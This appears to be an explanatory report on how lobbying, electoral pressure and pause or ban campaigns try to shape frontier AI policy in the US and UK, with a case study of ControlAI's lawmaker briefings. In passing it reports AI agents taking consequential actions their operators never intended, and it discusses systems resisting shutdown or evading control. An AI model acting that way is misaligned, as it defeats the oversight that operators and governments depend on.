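# Lobbying, elections and calls for a pause: how political strategies have tried to steer AI development

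## The three strategies and the people who decide

Political campaigns over artificial intelligence (AI) try either to get governments to change how companies build and release their most capable systems or to keep governments from interfering. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can work for hours or days as "agents", taking actions on computers to finish a task a person has set. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, then minister for AI, told the British Parliament that agents had several times that summer taken consequential steps their operators never intended.

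People who want to change the course of AI development have mainly used three strategies. They brief and lobby officials, they try to make AI an election issue, and some campaign for a halt to work on the most advanced systems.

### How each strategy works

Targeted advocacy means briefing particular officials or legislators, drafting text for them, or lobbying them on a bill. An advocate may need to persuade only a handful of people, or a single committee chair. The advocate wants a specific act, such as a vote, a new clause or an export licence, and usually persuades them by offering information they lack, wording they can use, or reassurance that others will back them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from industry. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, cultivated a close relationship with President Donald Trump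 and lobbied for months, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Targeted advocacy involves few steps, but it can still fail. An official may agree but have no power over the decision, and anyone else with access can ask for the opposite.

Voter pressure works through what politicians expect voters to reward or punish. Voters have to favor stricter rules, and AI also needs salience, which is how much an issue weighs in people's votes. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as saying that the group's own polling found 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That number measures opinion, and a candidate can safely ignore it if those same voters choose based on the price of groceries. Even a salient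 issue yields nothing until politicians connect it to a particular bill and expect voters to notice how they vote on it.

A pause is a temporary halt to some defined AI work, which ends on a set date or when developers or governments meet stated conditions. A ban has no built-in end, and campaigners usually aim it at superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most cognitive tasks, though bills define it in different ways. Campaigning for either requires more steps to succeed than the other two strategies. Enough of the public and the political class must come to see a halt as reasonable, and a government must then impose it on every developer within its reach. Most versions also need a way to verify compliance and the cooperation of other governments, since the work could otherwise move abroad. Pause campaigners brief legislators and back candidates as other groups do, and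 they also use protests and open letters, but their strategy differs mainly in how much it demands.

### Who can compel what

Only Congress can write standing rules that bind every AI company in the United States. Its majority party picks the committee chairs, decides which bills reach the floor, and can force executives to hand over documents and testify. Advocates gain little unless they persuade the chair whose committee has jurisdiction over their proposal, and chairs guard that jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

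The president signs or vetoes bills and directs the federal agencies. Two actions in June 2026 showed the extent and limits of what he can do about AI without a new law. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which companies may volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no mandatory licence, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that regulation would have to come from Congress. Ten days later the government used an existing power, export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff, from two of its new models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls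 on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited a launch after a similar government request. A president can thus take a finished model off the market almost overnight if a national-security power applies, but export controls are a poor basis for standing duties such as audits or incident reports.

Responsibility inside the administration has also shifted. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

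State legislatures and governors can bind companies that do business in their states, and state attorneys general can take those companies to court. In December 2025, Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing so anyway. A federal statute could override state laws, but a presidential warning alone can't repeal them.

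In the United Kingdom, ministers normally command a majority in the House of Commons and control most of its timetable, so persuading one minister can achieve more than persuading dozens of backbenchers. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government replied that this was not the right approach. Without ministers' support, such a proposal has to go through Parliament as a private member's bill, which is introduced by a member who is not a minister, and few of those become law.

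British ministers have little power to compel AI companies. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that this work depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of a "power to stop". The committee recommends a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, but creating one would require legislation. Burnham has taken some steps. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Breese's *UK wants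 to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that his government still disagreed in October about how far domestic rules should go.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then adopt them. The Commission also enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024, which was written with general-purpose models in mind. Neither the British government nor the US federal government has such a law. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

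The companies don't need anyone's vote to decide what to train, when to stop and who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, but a company can bind only itself. Developers told the British committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law, however, the evidence showed that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

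### Washington after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) put their lead in the national House vote at 14 points. After a recount in Minnesota ended on 3 December, CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* projected a House of 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans. Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029.

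A bill needs 218 votes to pass a full House, so Democrats can pass one there even if dozens of their own members vote against it. The Senate is harder because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a delaying tactic. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) says Democrats would have to recruit at least four Republican senators. If the president then vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber pass it again, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On the current count, if no Democrat defects, supporters would need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against a president of their own party.

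Before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. On 20 November he softened this a little, saying he might work with Democrats on healthcare. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety too. "He changes his mind every day," Sanders said in an interview reported by McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. The history of the June order gives this view a little support. Trump called off a signing in May because he feared slowing American companies, then signed a version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and kept the review voluntary.

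The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* concludes that narrow, light-touch bills are the most likely to become law because the veto will stop the rest. Cato welcomes that outcome, but the forecast holds up whether or not one shares its preference. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that bipartisan interest could lead to some laws but that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

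Some routes avoid a direct fight over a presidential veto. In November, lawmakers from both parties were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, which a president can reject only as a whole. Congressional investigations and state laws do not need the president's signature. The same elections gave Democrats 30 of the 50 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and full control of six more states.

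### What the campaigns want

The people who use these methods disagree about their goals. Some want light national rules, often with preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. Their best-known argument is that the United States leads China in AI and could lose that lead if rules slow its companies. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," Trump told technology executives in September. They also argue that delay would sacrifice benefits in medicine, science and growth. The British committee, though it favors binding rules, calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the country's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The Cato Institute worries that an official who can shut down a model could use that power against a company he dislikes, so it would require the government to prove its case to a judge.

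A second group wants binding safety rules while development continues. The FRONTIER Act, which the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Supporters of such rules argue that companies should not be the judges of their own safety when failures can hurt outsiders, and that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it. They do not all agree on which safeguards to require. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers to maintain a working off switch. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring because, in his view, AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown.

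The case for a conditional pause is that if AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, a halt would give safeguards time to catch up. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until federal safeguards are in place. The premise has official support in Britain. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that Burnham told MPs the AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that AI could outrun human control on its current course. Burnham proposes international guardrails and has not called for a pause.

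Supporters of a ban doubt that any safeguard would be enough. They argue that nobody knows how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers and that a single failure could be irreversible, so an audit cannot make it acceptable to try building one. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Giella that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. A ban on superintelligence can leave ordinary AI products alone. Some proposals, such as the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combine a ban with a pause.

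China divides these camps more than any other subject. People who expect AI to remain controllable think a halt that binds only American firms would give China an advantage. Those who expect superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it see no benefit in building it first, and want an agreement that also covers China. Much of this dispute is factual: how likely loss of control is, how close the Chinese companies are, and whether either government would keep an agreement.

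None of these aims requires a particular method. Anthropic drafted an AI bill and pitched it to lawmakers. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists before Huang's appearances at congressional hearings in December. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, won a House seat with a campaign centered on opposing local data centers, and he called for a pause on AI development. Supporters of lighter rules and supporters of stricter ones both paid for election advertising in 2026 through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A group that wants to ban superintelligence may still spend next year lobbying for incident reports, because four Republican senators might vote for those.

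## How to tell whether a campaign changed policy

If Congress passes an incident-reporting law in 2027, lobbyists who supplied wording for it will claim credit. So will the super PACs that helped elect its sponsors, and perhaps the campaigners whose demand for a pause made a reporting requirement look mild. To check whether any of these claims is true, a researcher has to work out how far the campaign got toward changing what AI developers do, and whether the same thing would have happened without it.

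### A ladder of outcomes

Campaigns report very different things as success, so it helps to put them in order.

| Rung | What it looks like | Why the next rung may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An official or senior aide takes a meeting | Officials meet people on every side |
| Attention | The official asks for more, or a committee holds a hearing | A hearing can end without a proposal |
| Public position | A legislator signs a statement or cosponsors a bill | Signing costs little, and the signer may not control the bill |
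| Bill text | The campaign's wording appears in a bill | Most bills never reach a final vote, and amendments can gut them |
| Enactment | The bill becomes law | A regulator needs staff, money and the will to act |
| Enforcement | A regulator demands documents, inspects or fines | A developer may comply on paper or absorb the fine |
| Changed conduct | A developer tests, delays, restricts or drops a model when it otherwise would not have | Whether this made anyone safer is a separate question |

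Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next because different people control each stage, and each usually requires more from them than the last. A legislator can sign a statement in a minute without losing anything. The signatures the campaign group ControlAI has gathered from lawmakers are therefore evidence of their public positions, but weak evidence of how they will vote.

A favorable vote doesn't always mean that a campaign changed policy. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to repeal a federal tax on telephone service. Phone companies paid for the campaign and recruited consumer groups to represent it in public. The House passed the repeal with only two votes against, but it then stalled in the Senate.

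The more steps a campaign has left, the lower its chance of completing them all. Suppose, to use an invented number, that it has an even chance of completing each step. A group that has just won its first meeting is six steps from changed conduct, so its chance of getting there is one half to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. Real chances will differ from step to step, and they probably get worse as a campaign grows, because campaigners start with the officials most likely to agree.

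The best evidence on access to policymakers comes from an experiment by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors, and randomly chose which offices to tell about the donations. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman report that people who called themselves donors got a hearing more readily than ordinary constituents. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about access, but the experiment did not measure what the offices did about policy afterwards.

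Governments sometimes skip steps, as when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 under an export-control directive that needed no new bill. Laws can also be undone after they pass. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, contrasts American airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone over the following years. It advises funders to judge a campaign partly by whether it has a plan for protecting what it wins.

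### How often lobbying changes policy

Most people know lobbying through scandals and famous victories, which are a poor guide to the ordinary case. Frank Baumgartner, a political scientist, told the university magazine UNC Endeavors that nobody can generalize about lobbying by reading newspapers. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008; published as a book in 2009) drew a fairer sample of lobbying organizations from the disclosure reports they must file in Washington, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last federal issue that had crossed his or her desk.

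This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted everyone involved into 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. They followed each issue for about four years.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* after two years, and on 58 after four years. Of the changes on the other 40, the team counted 27 as significant and 13 as modest. The publisher's synopsis describes this as 60% of lobbying campaigns failing to change policy, which is a little misleading because on most of the issues where policy stayed the same, somebody had successfully lobbied to keep it that way.

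Spending was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues offer several reasons. A well-funded push for change tends to provoke well-funded opposition. Rich and poor groups often share a side, so they win or lose together. And existing law already reflects earlier lobbying victories. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner says of the wealthy in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

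Resources do matter. When the team compared each side's resources with its opponents' and held other factors constant, sides seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years at the 20th percentile of relative resources and a 32% chance at the 80th. For sides defending the status quo, the same shift raised the chance from 76% to 94%. After four years, better-resourced challengers no longer had an advantage. According to the synopsis, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, which is compatible with these figures because large mismatches were rare (the team found only 19).

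The president's position mattered more than money. If the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24% to 6%. If it pushed for change, the estimated chance that defenders of the existing policy would keep it fell from 88% to 29%. Trump's attitude is therefore probably a better guide than either side's budget to whether a federal AI bill will pass before January 2029.

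These are correlations, and groups spend where they think they can win. The data also predate super PACs. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the findings still hold.

The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of certain leading interest groups do influence which policies the government adopts. This seems to contradict the earlier findings, but Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both can be true because total spending cancels out across the two sides, while a small, entrenched top tier keeps getting its way.

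The status quo also has an advantage in AI policy, but which side benefits depends on the proposal. Federal law imposes few binding duties on AI developers, so inaction in Congress favors people who want light rules. When the same people ask Congress to override state laws, they need a bill to pass.

### What can pass for influence

Advocacy groups have to show donors results, which gives them a strong reason to exaggerate their part in a success. Teles and Schmitt think no successful campaign is the work of one organization. They compare the campaigns for American health reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, plenty of money and broad coalitions. Health reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". An evaluator who had studied only health reform could have mistaken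 all of its tactics for causes of its success.

Teles went further in *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview with the consultancy Firetail. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates' preparation loads the gun but mostly chance decides when it fires. On this view, a good strategy can fail for decades, and a bad one can look brilliant through luck.

A group can build an impressive record by supporting bills that were going to pass anyway, and a super PAC can achieve a high win rate by mostly backing candidates already favored to win. To correct for this, evaluators can compare the results with a forecast made before the campaign began by someone with no stake in the outcome, but campaigners seldom commission one.

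Sometimes an outside event affects both a campaign and policy. The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the Democratic landslide that November could each bring safety groups more donations and make legislators readier to act. The groups would then grow as more bills appeared, even if neither had much effect on the other. Similarly, *Pacific Standard* reports that the large reforms Baumgartner's team studied were linked far more often to a change of president than to contributions or the hiring of lobbyists. It helps to check whether officials had shifted their positions before the event, and whether legislators the campaign never approached shifted just as much.

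Counting new laws also misses much of what lobbyists do. The most common goal among the 214 sides was to protect the status quo. A bill that dies in committee attracts less attention than a new law, and the lobbyist who killed it may prefer that nobody know. Tallies of enacted laws therefore understate the influence of people who want less regulation. But most bills die anyway, so an industry lobbyist who takes credit for a dead bill needs as much scrutiny as a safety group that takes credit for a new law. Partial defeats are also easy to overlook. Trump's June order on AI testing counts as action on safety, but its shortened review period was a gain for opponents of a stronger order.

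### Following the drafts, and comparing cases

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision from documents, dates, drafts and interviews to see who caused what. In an abstract on BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, the methodologist James Mahoney says this work can establish that a first event happened, that a later outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. Campaigns' own reports usually document a meeting and a later law, but leave readers to infer that one led to the other.

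Suppose someone claims that AI companies got the review period in Trump's order cut to 30 days. If a draft written before the companies first raised the subject already contained that figure, the claim is almost certainly false. Methodologists call this a hoop test, because a true claim must pass it, though a false one may pass too. An email in which an official thanked a company for suggesting 30 days would be a smoking gun. It would strongly support the claim, but not finding one would only weaken it. A White House meeting a week before the change is a straw in the wind, or weak evidence, because companies hold such meetings all the time. BetterEvaluation also describes "doubly-definitive" evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but cautions that evaluators rarely find any.

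If a group's clause appears word for word in a bill, the group probably supplied the wording, but that doesn't prove it changed the policy. The sponsor may already have wanted such a clause and used a convenient draft. The records are also incomplete, since phone calls leave no drafts and American lobbying disclosures omit efforts to get citizens to contact Congress.

A group can get some idea of what would have happened without its campaign by comparing legislators it briefed with similar ones it didn't, or states where it campaigned with states where it didn't that considered nearly the same bill. But if it chose the legislators or states that were already most sympathetic, it will mistake that sympathy for the effect of its campaign. A group without enough staff to brief every legislator on its list could avoid this with little extra work by choosing at random whom to brief first.

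Published comparisons give reason to be cautious about large claims of influence. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, synthesizes research from 68 journals and concludes that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy. Nobody knows how far that result extends, because the underlying articles barely addressed whether their cases were typical.

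### What a campaign adds

The effect of a campaign is the difference between a bill's chance with the campaign and its chance without it, which is the baseline. The numbers in this example are invented. A campaign costs $2 million and raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 50%:

Cost per percentage point = $2 million ÷ (50 − 40) = $200,000

If the bill's true baseline was 48% rather than 40%, because a committee chair had already decided to support it, then the $2 million campaign added only two points. Each point cost $1 million, five times as much as the lower baseline implied. If the baseline was 50%, the campaign achieved nothing. If the campaign also provoked opponents who would otherwise have stayed home, the baseline could have been 52%, and the donors would have paid $2 million to make the bill less likely to pass.

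Nobody can estimate a bill's chance of passing to within a few percentage points, and knowing whether it passed doesn't help much, since bills with a 48% chance pass nearly as often as bills with a 50% chance. To detect a difference between passage rates of 40% and 50%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a researcher would need nearly 400 bills with a campaign and as many comparable bills without one. Detecting a difference between 48% and 50% would take almost 10,000 in each group. Any estimate of an AI campaign's cost per percentage point therefore depends on a judgment about the bill's chances without the campaign, and should be given as a range.

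Lobbying data provide a rough check on how much influence a group claims. In the model by Baumgartner and colleagues, challengers' chances differed by 15 points between poorly resourced and well-resourced sides, and a side could contain dozens of organizations. A single group that says it added ten points is claiming an effect two-thirds as large as that difference. It may be right if it reached the one undecided committee chair, but it should be able to name the chair and produce the relevant drafts.

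Enactment is also two steps short of changing what developers do. If a new law has only a one-in-four chance of changing their conduct, raising the probability of changed conduct by one percentage point costs four times as much as raising the probability of enactment by one point. That comes to $800,000 with the 40% baseline and $4 million with the 48% baseline.

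## Briefing legislators one at a time

An advocate with no contacts in a parliament can still write to its members and ask for a meeting. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has been doing this since late 2024 in the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most published accounts of its briefings come from ControlAI or people close to it, but parliamentary records are an independent source on what followed.

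### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's policy adviser Leticia García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to others cold, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When people didn't answer, she wrote again, often several times. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

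Parliamentarians had a practical reason to accept a 45-minute briefing, since nobody in their office had time to research AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

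Two ControlAI staff usually attend each briefing. They show the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the names of the AI scientists and company chief executives who signed it. Then they explain that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, and so cannot fully explain how the systems work. They compare AI with bridges and new drugs, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them.

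Some objections come up repeatedly. If a parliamentarian suspects the chief executives of exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, and she suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same from meeting to meeting and uses the rest to try new arguments.

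The briefers then ask the legislator to sign a public statement. Signatories acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They also declare that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement is easier to sign than it may look, because the sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, a Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its own promise, and the text does not mention a ban.

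Staffers and MPs who saw the text early told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that she sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word because it reflected what the experts had said, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. The prediction was wrong, but there was no milder version to compare the text with, so it's impossible to say whether the word attracted signatories or put them off.

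Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now explains earlier in the conversation what a backbencher can do, such as question ministers, speak in a debate or table an amendment. She also advises campaigners to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal are essential, so that they don't lose a supporter over a detail.

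Researchers often brief Parliament without asking for a public commitment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university group, spent months preparing short briefings for Parliament's Evidence Week in 2026 on how Britain could secure access to frontier AI. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) reports that many of the conversations ended with an exchange of contact details. Those contacts may prove useful, but they don't show who agreed with the researchers.

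### What the conversion rate leaves out

The fullest figures come from a comparison that lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on UK parliamentarians. About 48.5% of the politicians it met later signed.

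That rate covers only politicians who attended a meeting and did not already support the campaign. It excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. There seem to have been quite a few of them, because even if all 160 meetings had been with different undecided politicians, a 48.5% rate would produce only about 78 signatures, well short of 125. The rate also excludes everyone who ignored or declined the invitation. In a 2026 post, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti describes the UK campaign as starting with cold outreach to all lawmakers. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

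The rate had risen from about one in three in May 2025, an increase García Martínez credits to early supporters. The first ten were the hardest to get, because each had to take a public position almost alone. After 40 or 50 had signed up, supporters began introducing colleagues, and hesitant MPs could see names they trusted. She also mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Sign-up figures alone are not enough to separate these influences.

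In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but judging by the published counts, recruitment seems to have been slowing already. She had briefed about 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and at a one-in-three rate, about 25 of them would have signed. By the end of January 2026 there were more than 110 signatories, a gain of around ten a month. The campaign then added at most 15 in the three months to May, and in late July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125". ControlAI's staff may have been spending more time on legislation by then, and they may also have been running out of sympathetic people to ask.

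### From signatures to bills

Supporters soon raised the subject in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate in the Lords on keeping advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service (Parallel Parliament, 2026). García Martínez reports a second Lords debate that month, and one of the two focused on an international moratorium.

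Peers also questioned ministers repeatedly but got little commitment. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Lord Hunt asked in January how the government planned to regulate it, she replied that people still disagreed about whether it was achievable. In February Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, asked when superintelligence would arrive. The government's spokesman mentioned forecasts of 2030 and promised to "legislate where necessary".

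The campaign's first legislative text was new clause 12 (NC12), which Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled in March 2026 as an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group worked with Sobel on the proposal.

NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister power to order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems running in it, during an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have had seven days to report to Parliament, and the operator could have gone to the High Court. A separate duty to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies specifically covered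 "superintelligent AI". Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full text of NC12.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Sobel told the House that he would not push it to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. The minister answered that the bill already allowed the government to direct regulated organizations during a national-security threat, and that it could order one to stop using an AI model and isolate it. ControlAI therefore can't claim that power as a concession. MPs voted on three other proposed changes and rejected each by at least 84 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then passed the Commons without NC12.

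Sobel introduced a more ambitious measure on 8 September, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK, restrict work leading towards it, and require the government to seek an international ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by displacing or evading the people meant to control it, so a court would not have to decide whether the system was cleverer than a human.

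*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national-security risks. The bill has not become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use bills without government backing to draw attention to an issue, and this bill did draw attention. About 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back it, fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May.

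On the ladder of outcomes, ControlAI has reached bill text. Process tracing is unusually easy here because nobody disputes who drafted Sobel's bill. It is much harder to know whether ControlAI has influenced what ministers will do next. The Commons business committee wants a regulator with a "power to stop", which sounds like NC12, but that doesn't show where the committee got the idea. Burnham's decision to give his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings pleased Berger, but it could just as easily have been a response to the year's AI incidents.

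### Why supporters cannot deliver a law

About 46 MPs, most of them backbenchers, are far short of the 326 needed for a majority in the Commons. Party whips, who tell MPs how their leaders want them to vote, make a majority even harder to reach. A Labour MP can sign ControlAI's statement without defying the whips. But if Sobel had forced a vote on NC12 against the government's wishes, his Labour supporters would have had to choose between the clause and their party, and the clause would almost certainly have been defeated.

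MPs sometimes rebel. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips and voted for a referendum on leaving the European Union. The motion failed, and the referendum took place only after the party's leaders had adopted the idea. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but that was before Burnham took over. lgonza counted about one disclosed meeting between ControlAI and a minister over a period in which AI companies and their allies had hundreds.

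A legislator's lack of staff helps an advocate get a first meeting but becomes a problem afterwards, because an office that couldn't research AI is unlikely to draft a bill on it or follow an amendment through committee. ControlAI does the drafting itself, which limits the work to what its three people can handle. Elections can also remove supporters from office. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative politicians, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after ControlAI's count of 125, so some of its 32 devolved signatories may no longer hold office.

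ControlAI is trying the same method in other countries. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The group says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, at which Miotti testified. In Washington, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and people from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Members of Congress are less dependent on their leaders than British backbenchers and can introduce ambitious bills of their own, as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did later in September with their proposed ban on superintelligence.

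### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they had found in recent British politics. They compared it with eight others.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of UK and devolved legislatures | 16 months | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
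| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed an EU referendum |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a caucus with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | Signed open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Made a voting pledge |
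| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a parliamentary motion |

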